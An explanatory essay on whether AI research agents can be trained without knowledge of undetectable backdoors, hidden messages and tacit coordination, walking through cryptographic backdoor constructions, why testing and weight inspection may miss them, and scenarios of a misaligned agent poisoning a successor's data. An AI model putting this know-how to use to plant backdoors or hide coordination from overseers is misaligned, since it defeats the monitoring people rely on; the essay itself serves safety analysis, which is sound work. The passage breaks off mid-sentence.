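# Undetectable Backdoors, Hidden Messages and Tacit Coordination: Can AI Research Agents Do Without the Knowledge?

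## The question and the concepts it rests on

A research agent is an AI model that carries out machine-learning research or engineering. It writes training code, launches experiments, monitors runs for faults and prepares data, sometimes for later models. Such agents do a growing share of the work at the companies that build AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model. People still decide what to work on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning in OpenAI's usage data up to August. Anthropic uses its Claude models to generate training data, write research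 code, monitor other agents and assess newly trained models.

An agent in that position helps shape its successors, which is a problem if it is misaligned. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. In a February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described two ways such a system could help or influence later models. It could leave security holes in the company's software that later models, but not staff, would easily find, or it could poison a successor's training data so that the successor pursued some chosen goal in certain circumstances. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have goals that would lead it to do either, and relied on monitoring and review to catch attempts. By August the company had raised its estimate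 of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Monitoring and review work only if tampering leaves traces that somebody can find. A further proposal is therefore to train the agents without the specialised knowledge they would need to tamper without leaving traces. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* presents an early, broad version of this proposal, and Roger, in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), argues for removing selected knowledge from models to make a takeover harder for misaligned ones. The obvious objection is that removing knowledge would make the agents less useful. A post in the discussion thread *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* raises the idea of filtering out everything about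 programming but doubts that any company would do it, because coding ability is a large part of why these systems exist. A narrower approach would remove only the knowledge that undetectable tampering requires and keep programming and security skills. Whether this is possible depends on what the tampering consists of.

### Three techniques

A backdoor is a planted mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change a model's output on inputs of their choice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back, finds it accurate and starts using it. But the contractor has built in an override that approves the loan if the last few digits of the requested amount fit a secret pattern, and can now sell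 customers the right digits. An input altered in this way is called a trigger. Ordinary applications almost never contain the pattern, so the model passes the bank's accuracy test without activating the override. A research agent that trains a model is in the same position as the contractor.

Steganography hides a message in ordinary-looking content so that an observer cannot tell a message is there. For example, if a prisoner writes home in cipher, the guard who reads the mail will see gibberish and keep the letter. But the prisoner can choose words so that the first letters of the sentences spell out a date, and the guard will see only news about the food and the weather. Cryptographers call an innocent letter covertext and one with a hidden message stegotext. A guard who has heard of the first-letter trick will check for it, so serious methods aim to produce stegotext that a guard cannot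 tell from covertext even with full knowledge of the method, as long as the key stays secret. An agent's reports, code comments and machine-written training data could all hide a message to another model.

Tacit coordination requires no messages. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet in a city on Saturday but forgot to settle where, and they cannot reach each other. Each tries to guess where the other will go, knowing that the other is doing the same, and both may well go to the clock at the main station. They may choose the station because it stands out and each can expect the other to notice that, even if other places would be just as good for meeting. The economist Thomas Schelling made such cases famous, and an option like the station is called a focal point or Schelling point. Separate instances of one AI model are an obvious concern, because identical weights may lead them to find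 the same option conspicuous. An overseer could not detect this kind of coordination by intercepting their messages, since they need not send any.

### What it means for a test to fail

Cryptographers define "undetectable" with a game between an attacker and a tester. In the version for backdoors, a referee flips a coin in private. On heads the referee trains a model honestly, and on tails the attacker trains it and plants a backdoor. The tester then examines the model and answers "clean" or "backdoored". Because blind guessing is right half the time, the tester is scored by its advantage, which is the probability of answering "backdoored" when the model has a backdoor minus the probability of giving that answer when the model is clean. A tester who answers "backdoored" for 70% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.2 and is right 60% of the time. The tester may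 know everything about the attacker's method except the secret key.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester has more than a negligible advantage. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which can be thought of as the length of the secret key in bits. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying every possible key is not efficient, because it takes 2ⁿ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. At n = 100, n³ is a million while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, and a machine doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to try every key. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it drops below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n³ is not. Negligible is defined this way so that repetition does not help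 a tester, who could make n³ attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, and still have only a negligible chance overall.

These definitions describe what happens as n grows, but a real model has a fixed size, so someone has to choose a value of n. Goldwasser and colleagues mention 2048 for one of their constructions, with inputs much longer than that.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage in telling samples of one from samples of the other. Statistical closeness is a different property, and the difference matters for everything that follows. It means that the total variation distance is small, this distance being the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. The gap caps the advantage of every tester, however much computing power the tester has. A fair coin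 and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are 0.01 apart, so nobody can get an advantage above 0.01 from a single flip. (Given ten thousand flips a tester would do much better, because small distances build up over repeated samples.)

Distributions can be far apart statistically and still look alike to any feasible test. Suppose a program stretches a random 100-bit key into a 200-bit string. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰ strings of that length. A tester with unlimited time could list every possible output, check whether a given string is on the list, and almost never be wrong about whether it came from the program or was picked at random. No real computer can finish the list, and nobody knows a shortcut for well-designed programs of this kind. When two distributions are statistically close, a sample gives even a tester with unlimited time hardly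 any evidence of which one it came from.

Most of modern cryptography rests on hardness assumptions, which are assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve because nobody knows a shortcut. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3233 is quick on paper, but factoring 3233 takes longer, and for products of six hundred digits no known method on ordinary computers finishes in any reasonable time. A proof that a backdoor is undetectable usually takes the form of a reduction, which shows how to turn any efficient tester that catches the backdoor into an efficient algorithm for the hard problem. No such tester exists if the problem really is hard, so the guarantee holds unless someone finds a fast algorithm for it.

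For some results, Goldwasser and colleagues need only the general assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For others, they need specific problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to be hard even for quantum computers. One such problem is to estimate the smallest distance between any two grid points, which a person can do by eye in two dimensions.

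The game also depends on what the tester can see. Under black-box access, the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, like a customer filing loan applications. Under white-box access, the tester can also read the weights and the code, as the bank can once the contractor has handed over the file. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker setting, in which the tester learns only averages such as the model's mean error. They use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe the tester's access, while other security researchers often use the terms for the attacker's. White-box access matters most for an AI company checking its own models, since the company has all the weights.

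Another tool is the digital signature, which a phone checks before it installs an update. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. One generates a private signing key and a public verification key, another signs a message with the private key, and the third uses the public key to accept or reject a signature. A simplified version of RSA is small enough to try by hand. Suppose the public key is the pair 3233 and 17. A signature is valid if raising it to the 17th power and dividing by 3233 leaves a remainder equal to the message. For example, 588 is a valid signature on the message 65. The private key is 2753, and its owner computed 588 by raising 65 to the power 2753 and taking the remainder after division by 3233. Anyone who can factor 3233 can work out the private key, so real keys use enormous numbers. Real schemes also add other protections.

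Security for signatures is also defined by a game. A forger gets the public key, may request signatures on any messages, and wins by producing a valid message-signature pair that it was not given. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger wins with only negligible probability. Signatures are useful to someone planting a backdoor because everyone can read the checking procedure, but reading it does not help them produce an input that passes.

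### Separability, and four routes to an answer

Signatures, hardness assumptions and indistinguishability are ordinary course material for a security engineer, and an agent that reviews login code or update software needs them. Developers therefore have to ask both whether they can remove the knowledge behind the three techniques and what else the agent would lose if they did.

Separability is the degree to which developers can remove one body of knowledge from a model without lowering its performance on other tasks. Developers can measure it by comparing a model with a counterpart that lacks the knowledge. They produce the counterpart either by data filtering (removing documents or smaller pieces of text on the subject before training) or by unlearning (changing the model after training). T is the drop in score on the target knowledge, and C is the drop on the tasks they want to preserve.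 The knowledge is separable to the extent that T can be large while C stays near zero. For example, a model might score 80% on a four-option test about tampering methods and 75% on a test of general security. A counterpart that scores 27% and 74% has lost nearly all the target knowledge, since blind guessing gives 25%, and almost nothing elsewhere. A counterpart that scores 27% and 50% has also lost the target knowledge, but it has lost too much general security knowledge to be a useful security reviewer.

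Researchers who study removal already consider both quantities. Anthropic pretrained models from scratch on filtered data and examined both their harmful knowledge and their general capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering methods by how much each reduces desired capabilities for the same reduction in undesired ones.

Each number can be misleading. An average over many tasks may hide a large loss in a related subject. The related subjects here are cryptography, secure programming and the study of attacks on models, and a research agent should keep its knowledge of all three. T has a different weakness, because a model can stop showing knowledge that is still in its weights. Roger describes a check for this, which is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that do not follow from them. If its accuracy on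 those others recovers, the knowledge was still in the weights.

How a model arrives at an answer also matters. For example, a model may have stored the fact that a backdoor can be built from a signature scheme, because the paper was in its training data. It may have the skill to write signature-checking code and build it into a neural network, whether or not its training data described the construction. It may derive the idea by reasoning from general knowledge of signatures and networks. Or it may find the idea through a search tool or in a document it was given.

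Removal acts on the first two. Roger sees no sharp boundary between them, since even writing Python depends on stored syntax and patterns that developers could in principle remove. Removal cannot stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, and it does not affect lookup, which developers would have to control by limiting what the agent can read. Whether a model could derive the removed knowledge depends on the subject. Roger thinks virology and most facts about an AI company's situation would be very hard to rediscover from scratch, but that a model with enough time to reason could probably rediscover known classes of software vulnerability. He thinks removing those would still help if someone did at least basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* is more optimistic, arguing that a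 model almost certainly could not derive from scratch what it would need to know about itself, its overseers and their countermeasures. That may be right for facts about particular people and safeguards, but a model could work out a mathematical construction without observing the world if it had the parts and enough skill to combine them.

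## Backdoors that testing cannot reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a contractor can alter any classifier so that no feasible amount of testing exposes the change. A bank that receives a loan model from a contractor may therefore miss such a change, however many applications it tries the model on. The proof first defines what the contractor does and what the bank would have to notice.

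### Three algorithms and a key

The definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest training method, which the bank believes the contractor used. It takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 (approve) or −1 (refuse). Backdoor is the contractor's dishonest replacement for Train. It takes the same kind of examples and returns a classifier g together with a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes any application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′ for which g gives the opposite answer. The altered application must be within a fixed distance of the original, measured for example by the number of bits that differ. Without that limit, Activate could replace a bad application with a completely different good one, which requires no backdoor.

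The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell g from h with more than a negligible advantage, whatever distribution the examples come from. Undetectability is relative to a particular Train, because a model that would be unusual for one training method may be typical of another. If Train produces accurate models, the contractor's Backdoor must too, because a tester could detect a drop in accuracy.

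The definition alone admits some cases that nobody would call a backdoor. Many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny, carefully chosen change that makes the classifier change its answer. Anyone who has the model can often find them by a routine search. If Train produces such models, a contractor could satisfy the definition by training honestly and using that search as Activate. No tester could detect the backdoor because there would be none. Vaikuntanathan, one of the paper's four authors, later added the missing condition in his lecture slides *Cryptography and AI*, which require that changing the output be hard for anyone without the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) raises the same problem and measures a backdoor's strength by how far the key holder can outdo everyone else.

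A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers with black-box access cannot tell g from h, and white-box undetectable if testers with white-box access cannot. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, a tester who holds the weights can also run every query a black-box tester can.

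Some clients can realistically do only black-box testing. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a company with no machine-learning staff that hands over its data, lets the contractor choose the network and only tries out the result. People who use a model over the internet are also limited to black-box testing, but an AI company that checks its own models is not.

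### What a leaked trigger gives away

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which concerns people who obtain working triggers. Suppose the contractor sells altered applications to a hundred customers, who then compare them. The contractor has lost control of the backdoor if the customers can work out how to alter an application for a friend. The backdoor is non-replicable if the hundred examples leave them no better able to do this than before.

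The formal definition compares two attackers, one that has only the model and one that can also request altered versions of as many inputs as it likes. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but receive different answers. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker that can request altered inputs, some efficient attacker with only the model does as well, up to a negligible difference.

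The comparison is necessary because an honestly trained model may have adversarial examples of its own, and no construction can stop people from finding those. An attacker who is given an altered application x′ could also look for an ordinary application close to it and present the two as a new discovery. To rule this out, the altered application in the pair must be one that the attacker was not given.

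Non-replicability is independent of undetectability. A backdoor might be easy to spot and impossible to copy, or the reverse.

### A checksum, and why it is weak

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their method with a simple version that uses no cryptography. The contractor divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits, one for each group. A component added beside the original network counts the non-negative numbers in each group and records 1 if the count is odd or 0 if it is even. If the n results match the secret string, the component determines the output; otherwise, the network gives its original answer.

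A miniature version has twelve numbers in four groups of three, with the secret string 1011. Suppose an application has one, one, two and three non-negative numbers in its groups. Its results are 1101, which disagree with the secret in the second and third groups. Flipping the sign of one number in each of those groups makes the application pass. In general, n sign flips are enough. Another number, chosen in advance, determines which answer the component gives, so the attacker changes only the signs of at most n + 1 numbers.

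Someone who does not know the secret string has one chance in 2ⁿ of passing the checksum with any particular input. For n = 4 that is one in sixteen, so a tester would soon find the backdoor, but for n = 128 the tester has practically no chance of finding it. The checksum therefore works very well against a tester who can only submit inputs. Each failed attempt only rules out that guess, so unlimited computing power would not help, and the argument needs no hardness assumption.

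The backdoor is replicable, so its owner cannot keep it exclusive once somebody sees more than answers to queries. The secret string is part of the added component, so anyone who reads the network can find it and then trigger the backdoor at will. Leaked examples are just as damaging, because every application that passes the check has group results equal to the secret string. A customer who knows the grouping can read the whole string from a single purchase, and customers who do not know it can work it out from enough purchases.

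### A signature in place of the checksum

The contractor fixes this by replacing the secret string with a signature check, which people can read without learning how to pass it. The contractor generates a key pair, builds the public key into the model and keeps the private key as the backdoor key.

The altered model g treats every input as having three parts: a main part w, a single bit y, and a block s that is long enough to hold a signature. It then follows this rule:

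- If s is a valid signature on w and y together, g ignores the original model and gives the answer that y encodes.
- In every other case, g gives the answer that the original model h gives to the whole input.

To activate the backdoor, the contractor takes an application, sets y to the desired answer, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into s. The main part stays the same. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits change.

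The small RSA key from the previous section illustrates the rule, if we leave out the bit y. The public key is 3233 and 17, and 588 is a valid signature on the message 65. Suppose the main part of an application encodes 65. If the last field contains 588, the model raises 588 to the 17th power, divides by 3233, gets the remainder 65 and approves the loan. With 587 in that field, the remainder is different and the application gets an ordinary assessment.

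A tester should be unable to find an input on which g and h differ, because the two models can differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Until it submits such an input, the tester receives the same replies from g as it would from h, so its advantage is at most its probability of ever submitting one.

Suppose an efficient tester could, with more than negligible probability, submit an input that passes the signature check. A forger could then use that tester to forge a signature. Given only someone else's public key, the forger trains an ordinary model, attaches the check for that key, and lets the tester query the combination. The forger runs the public verification procedure on each input the tester submits. When an input passes, the forger has a valid signature that the key's owner never made. This doesn't require the private key, because the forger only checks signatures. If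 the signature scheme is secure, no efficient forger can succeed with more than negligible probability, so no such tester exists.

The argument still holds if the tester can read g. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that someone with the full description of the altered model cannot efficiently find any input on which its output differs from the original's. They may well see that the model contains a signature check, but they would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

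The proof needs a signature scheme that resists forgery on every message, including meaningless ones. The RSA miniature doesn't meet this requirement. Without the private key, anyone can pick 2 as a signature, raise it to the 17th power, divide by 3233 and get the remainder 1752, which makes 2 a valid signature on 1752. This is little use to a thief who wants to sign a particular bank transfer, but it would help a tester who has read the public key, because the tester can use any application on which the models differ, even an odd one. Real signature schemes include protections against this trick.

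Non-replicability follows from the same security property, which holds even against forgers who have seen many genuine signatures. Suppose an attacker has collected altered applications and produces a new pair of close inputs with different answers. The altered input cannot contain a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery, so it must exploit a weakness that the original model already had. The attacker could have found that weakness without the collected applications, by replacing the public key in the model with one of its own, making as many practice examples as it liked with the matching private key, and running the same attack.

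For all this, Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that one-way functions exist. Quanta Magazine concludes that undetectability is guaranteed as long as any kind of cryptography is possible. No mathematical advance could remove this backdoor and leave secure software updates intact, because it would have to break every signature scheme, including those the updates rely on.

### How unlikely a lucky guess is

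Cryptographers measure security in bits. NIST, the US standards agency, expects an attack on a scheme with S bits of security to take roughly 2^S basic operations. Micciancio and Walter (2018), in *On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives*, express the same intuition by comparing a k-bit scheme to an ideal one that an attacker can break only by searching through all k-bit keys.

Suppose that, at 128 bits, each input a tester submits has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of containing a valid signature. A tester who makes 2⁴⁰ guesses, about a trillion, then finds a differing input with probability of about 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or roughly three in a billion billion billion. Doubling the number of guesses only doubles this probability, so it remains negligible.

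This calculation covers only guessing, not a tester who finds a mathematical flaw in the signature scheme, steals the private key or reads the model's code. A checksum with 128 groups would give the same figure, although one leaked example can be enough to defeat it. The signature's advantage over the checksum appears after a leak or an inspection, and the proof by forgery covers those cases.

The figure also depends on the input having room for a signature. In the story of the bank, the secret pattern was in the last few digits of the requested amount. Four digits have only ten thousand possible values, so a suspicious bank could try them all. A 512-bit signature takes about 155 decimal digits, far too many for the amount field of a loan form. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that inputs are longer than the signature. Images and long documents easily meet that condition, unlike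 a form with a dozen short fields.

### Accuracy tests

The bank's accuracy test cannot find the backdoor, because g and h give the same answer to every application without a valid signature. Ordinary applications contain valid signatures at most negligibly often, since otherwise collecting applications would be a way to forge signatures. The two models therefore have practically the same accuracy on any set of ordinary data. The bank would have a better chance of finding the backdoor if it tested applications that arrived after the contractor began selling signatures, since some of those would contain one.

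Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, tested the construction on image classifiers. They attached a signature check to a standard network, ResNet-18, and hid messages and signatures in the pixels of test images. A single wrong pixel was enough to stop the backdoor from activating. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the clean network classified 92.26% of the unaltered test images correctly. When the images carried a signature in the wrong place, the clean and backdoored models both scored 92.29%. With the signature in the right place, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 0.80%. On ImageNet, a larger collection, both models scored 80.11% without a valid signature, and the backdoored model scored 1.03% with one.

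The experiment also ran into practical limits. A signature from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, takes up 2,420 bytes and did not fit into the CIFAR-10 images. Extracting and checking it in the ImageNet pictures took up to 25.8 times as long as the classification itself. The formal definition gives a black-box tester only the model's answers, not the response times, but a real tester can measure those too and might become suspicious of such a slow small classifier. Ngo and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce the delay.

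The same study put signature checks to legitimate uses. In one, an owner proves that a stolen model is theirs by showing that it responds to their signatures. In another, the model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. Building either protection requires much of the same knowledge as planting the backdoor.

### Certificates of robustness

Accuracy on ordinary data is little evidence of how a model handles rare inputs, so researchers have also looked for ways to certify robustness. A certificate is a proof that changing an input by less than a stated amount will not alter the model's answer. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) observes that a model certified against adversarial examples is also safe from backdoors that work the same way. A bank might therefore hope to require a certificate instead of searching for backdoors.

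Undetectable backdoors prevent any efficient procedure from reliably certifying that a model has no adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produces models with no adversarial examples, and a contractor plants an undetectable backdoor in one of them. Every application to the bank now has a nearby version that reverses the model's answer, so the model should not be certified. If an efficient procedure certified the honest models and rejected the backdoored ones, the bank could use it to tell them apart, which contradicts undetectability. An efficient procedure that certifies 90% of the honest models must therefore also certify 90% of the backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount. It can avoid false certificates only by rejecting almost every model, including the honest ones. The argument does not depend on how the training method works, so it applies to any future robust training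 method too.

The signature construction defeats certifying procedures that only query the model. A procedure that analyses the weights could detect the added signature check and refuse the certificate, so only a white-box undetectable backdoor would defeat that kind of procedure.

Certificates also cover changes only up to a given size. One that covers changes of up to ten bits may be correct for an ordinary application even if the model has a backdoor that requires changing several hundred. Nor do certificates address triggers outside their measure of distance, such as a physical object in a photograph. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* gives this as a reason why certification would not stop every backdoor even if it worked perfectly.

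### Persistence under gradient descent

Clients often train a model a little further on their own data before they use it, which might damage a planted backdoor by accident. The standard training method is gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if gradient descent leaves it unchanged. This means that the gradient of the error with respect to the weights is zero, so every step has length zero.

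Further training by gradient descent leaves most natural versions of the signature check unchanged. The client's data contain no valid signatures, so the check outputs "no" on every example. With the usual kinds of output unit, it still outputs "no" after a slight change to one of its weights. The error stays the same, so the gradient for that weight is zero and gradient descent does not change the weight. The rest of the model learns from the new data as usual, and the client sees nothing odd.

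Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that anyone can convert any neural network into a persistent one that computes the same function. The conversion places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two still form a majority. The final unit compares the number of votes with 1.5, but since the copies always agree, the count is either 0 or 3, and any threshold in between gives the same output. So no small change to any single weight affects the output, and the gradient is zero everywhere. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

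The general result is less of a threat than it sounds. The proof uses units that jump between 0 and 1, and networks made only of such units are unsuitable for gradient descent anyway. A client who trained a fully persistent network on new data and found that nothing had changed would also have good reason to be suspicious. The persistence of the signature check is more worrying, because it affects only the part that the contractor wants to protect. But the guarantee covers only gradient descent, so a client who found the check could still delete it.

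### What a reader of the weights can find

The construction's main weakness is that the signature check has to be somewhere in the delivered model. In the simplest version, the check is separate code beside the network. Kim, who co-wrote the paper, told Quanta Magazine that this code might just read "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different." A reviewer who reads the code will find the check. Moving it into the network's weights makes it less obvious, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) still describes it as easy to discover by white-box inspection.

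Goldwasser and colleagues are a little more guarded. They concede that a reader may be able to tell that the model has a backdoor, and say they did not try to hide the check. They also describe lattice-based signature schemes whose verification fits into a network of only four layers, which they think would look more like a naturally trained one. They could not prove that it would pass for one, and there is some reason to doubt it. Bogdanov and colleagues note that almost all known cryptographic systems rely on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, which neural networks do not easily express. Training on noisy data is unlikely to produce weights that carry out such arithmetic perfectly.

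Another idea is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. According to Quanta Magazine, the result might still look suspicious but would give a malicious trainer plausible deniability. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines obfuscation with signatures to make a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. However, Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far from practical and that the honest models used for comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits. If a company's ordinary training produces no such circuits, their presence alone would be suspicious.

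The signature construction would therefore be a poor way for a misaligned research agent to deceive its own employer. The agent would have to add a component that its task did not require, in code or weights that the company can read, and hope that neither people nor monitoring systems looked closely. The construction would work much better against customers and outside auditors who can only query the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues use a different construction to get past an inspector who reads everything. It adds no component and tampers only with the random numbers that the training algorithm uses to set its initial weights.

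## Backdoors that inspecting the weights cannot reveal

Nobody expects a pattern in the random numbers, or random coins, that set a network's initial weights. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, the contractor runs the client's training algorithm on the client's data but draws these numbers from a source that hides a secret pattern in them. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones, but the pattern lets the contractor change the finished model's answers.

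The client may be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor even after reading every weight, all the training data and the random numbers. A log of the random numbers is therefore no protection by itself, because the client also has to know where they came from.

### Random Fourier features

One construction uses a training method called random Fourier features. The network has a single hidden layer. Each unit in it multiplies every number in the input by its own random weight, adds up the products and a random offset, and takes the cosine of 2π times the total. Unit i therefore computes cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)), where x is the input, gᵢ the list of weights and bᵢ the offset. Training sets only how much each unit counts in a final sum, and the network answers +1 if that sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training doesn't change the random weights, so a pattern in them survives it.

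A cosine changes sign when its total moves by half a turn. For example, a total of 0.1 gives 0.81, and a total of 0.6 gives −0.81. With the contractor's weights, adding one secret list of numbers, the key, to any input moves every unit's total by almost exactly half a turn plus a whole number of turns. All the cosines change sign, so the final sum does too, and the model reverses its answer. This works however much each unit counts in the sum, so the contractor does not need to know what the model has learned. It works even if the client trains the final sum with a method meant to resist adversarial examples.

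The proof of undetectability rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. The problem is to tell which of two clouds of points a sample came from, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. One cloud has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. In the other, the points gather in thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to one secret direction, like a stack of pancakes. The "errors" are a slight blur in the layers. In three dimensions a person could turn the cloud around until the layers showed, but in hundreds there are far too many directions to try, and the layered cloud looks round from almost all of them. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that the problem is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices.

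Each unit's weights form one point in such a cloud. An honest contractor draws the points from the round cloud and a dishonest one from the layered cloud, so a tester who could spot the backdoor could also solve the lattice problem. This rules out several detection methods that look for unusual directions in a network's internal data.

However, the backdoor is easy to copy. The key holder activates it by adding the key to an input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any input.

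The client can also prevent the attack without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the contractor prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. An AI company could similarly choose the seed for its research agents, which is the short number from which standard software computes all the initial weights. A reviewer could then generate the weights again and check whether they match the ones the agent used. This is harder when the contractor also designs the training method, because there is then no agreed procedure to check against.

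### ReLU networks and sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues planted a similar backdoor in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that total is positive, and zero otherwise.

The hardness assumption here concerns sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and a direction is sparse if it involves only a few of the measured quantities. Suppose several hundred people each answer 10,000 questions, and their answers are random except that the answers to 30 of the questions are slightly correlated. To find those 30 by trial and error, a tester would have to search more than 10⁸⁷ possible sets. The assumption is that if the correlation is weak enough, no efficient method can even tell whether such a set exists.

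The evidence for this comes from a graph puzzle called planted clique. If a coin flip decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have a little over thirty members. If someone then picks 100 people and makes them all friends, that group is much larger than chance would produce, so checking every possible group would find it. But the known efficient methods need the planted group to be about as large as the square root of the population, which here is a thousand. An efficient method for detecting weak sparse directions would also solve planted clique in cases researchers believe are infeasible.

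In the backdoored network, the random weights vary slightly more along a secret sparse direction. The contractor triggers the backdoor by adding a multiple of that direction to the input, which spreads the units' totals further apart. ReLU units output 0 when their totals are negative, so a wider spread raises the sum of their outputs. For example, totals of 1 and −1 give outputs of 1 and 0, while totals of 3 and −3 give 3 and 0. The network compares the sum with a threshold, and the increase can push the sum above it.

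The guarantee is weaker than for random Fourier features. Eggen and colleagues note that a tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. They also say that nobody had optimised the construction or shown that it was useful in practice.

### Whether the key is worth having

Neither proof considers what people can do without the key. The cryptographers Christ and Gunn noticed that this matters for the random Fourier features construction. Bogdanov and colleagues, who report the observation, consider a backdoor worthwhile only if its strength is above 1. Here it is below 1, so someone who has the model but not the key can efficiently produce more powerful adversarial examples than the key provides. The tampering is still undetectable, but it doesn't give the contractor exclusive control. A misaligned agent that wanted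 a later model to have exclusive control would gain little more than convenience.

Both constructions also require the random weights to stay unchanged after they are drawn. Developers usually train all the layers of a network, which changes the initial weights many thousands of times. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial weights could survive such training.

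### Obfuscated networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues wanted a white-box undetectable backdoor that would work with any training method. They assume that an honest company trains a model and then obfuscates it before release to protect trade secrets and private training data. The obfuscation step converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network.

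The scrambling has to meet a standard called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under this standard, if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one was scrambled. The standard does not obviously cover backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that obfuscating a model would not by itself make its backdoor undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues address this with further cryptography, for which they assume that one-way functions exist. The resulting backdoor is also non-replicable. They think it is unlikely that backdoors can be both undetectable and non-replicable for every training method without some restriction, such as the obfuscation step.

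The method also extends to language models. The version for ordinary networks can hide a trigger in the least significant digits of an input, but text has no such digits, so the language-model version assumes a steganographic function that can hide the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt.

Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the constructions are impractical and that even the clean models contain obfuscated circuits. These objections are especially strong when the model that might be backdoored is a company's own research agent. The proof shows only that a backdoored obfuscated model looks like a clean obfuscated model, and a company that wants to study how its models work has a good reason not to obfuscate them. The result is more relevant to customers who accept obfuscated models from an outside supplier.

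### Unelicitable backdoors in transformers

Eggen and colleagues write that Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The resulting backdoor is unelicitable, meaning no efficient attacker can find an input that sets it off, even with all the weights.

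This defeats a common way of checking language models, in which testers try many prompts, or use the weights to search for prompts, to provoke bad behaviour. But a backdoor that is impossible to trigger without the key can still be visible. Eggen and colleagues say the construction falls short of full white-box undetectability. In this respect it resembles the signature check, which an inspector may be able to find but cannot activate. A company that found unexplained cryptographic machinery in a new model could refuse to deploy the model without learning what the machinery did.

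### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can barely detect

All the guarantees so far fail against a tester with unlimited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some deep networks can have backdoors that are statistically undetectable, so that even such a tester has only a small advantage. Their networks must meet three conditions:

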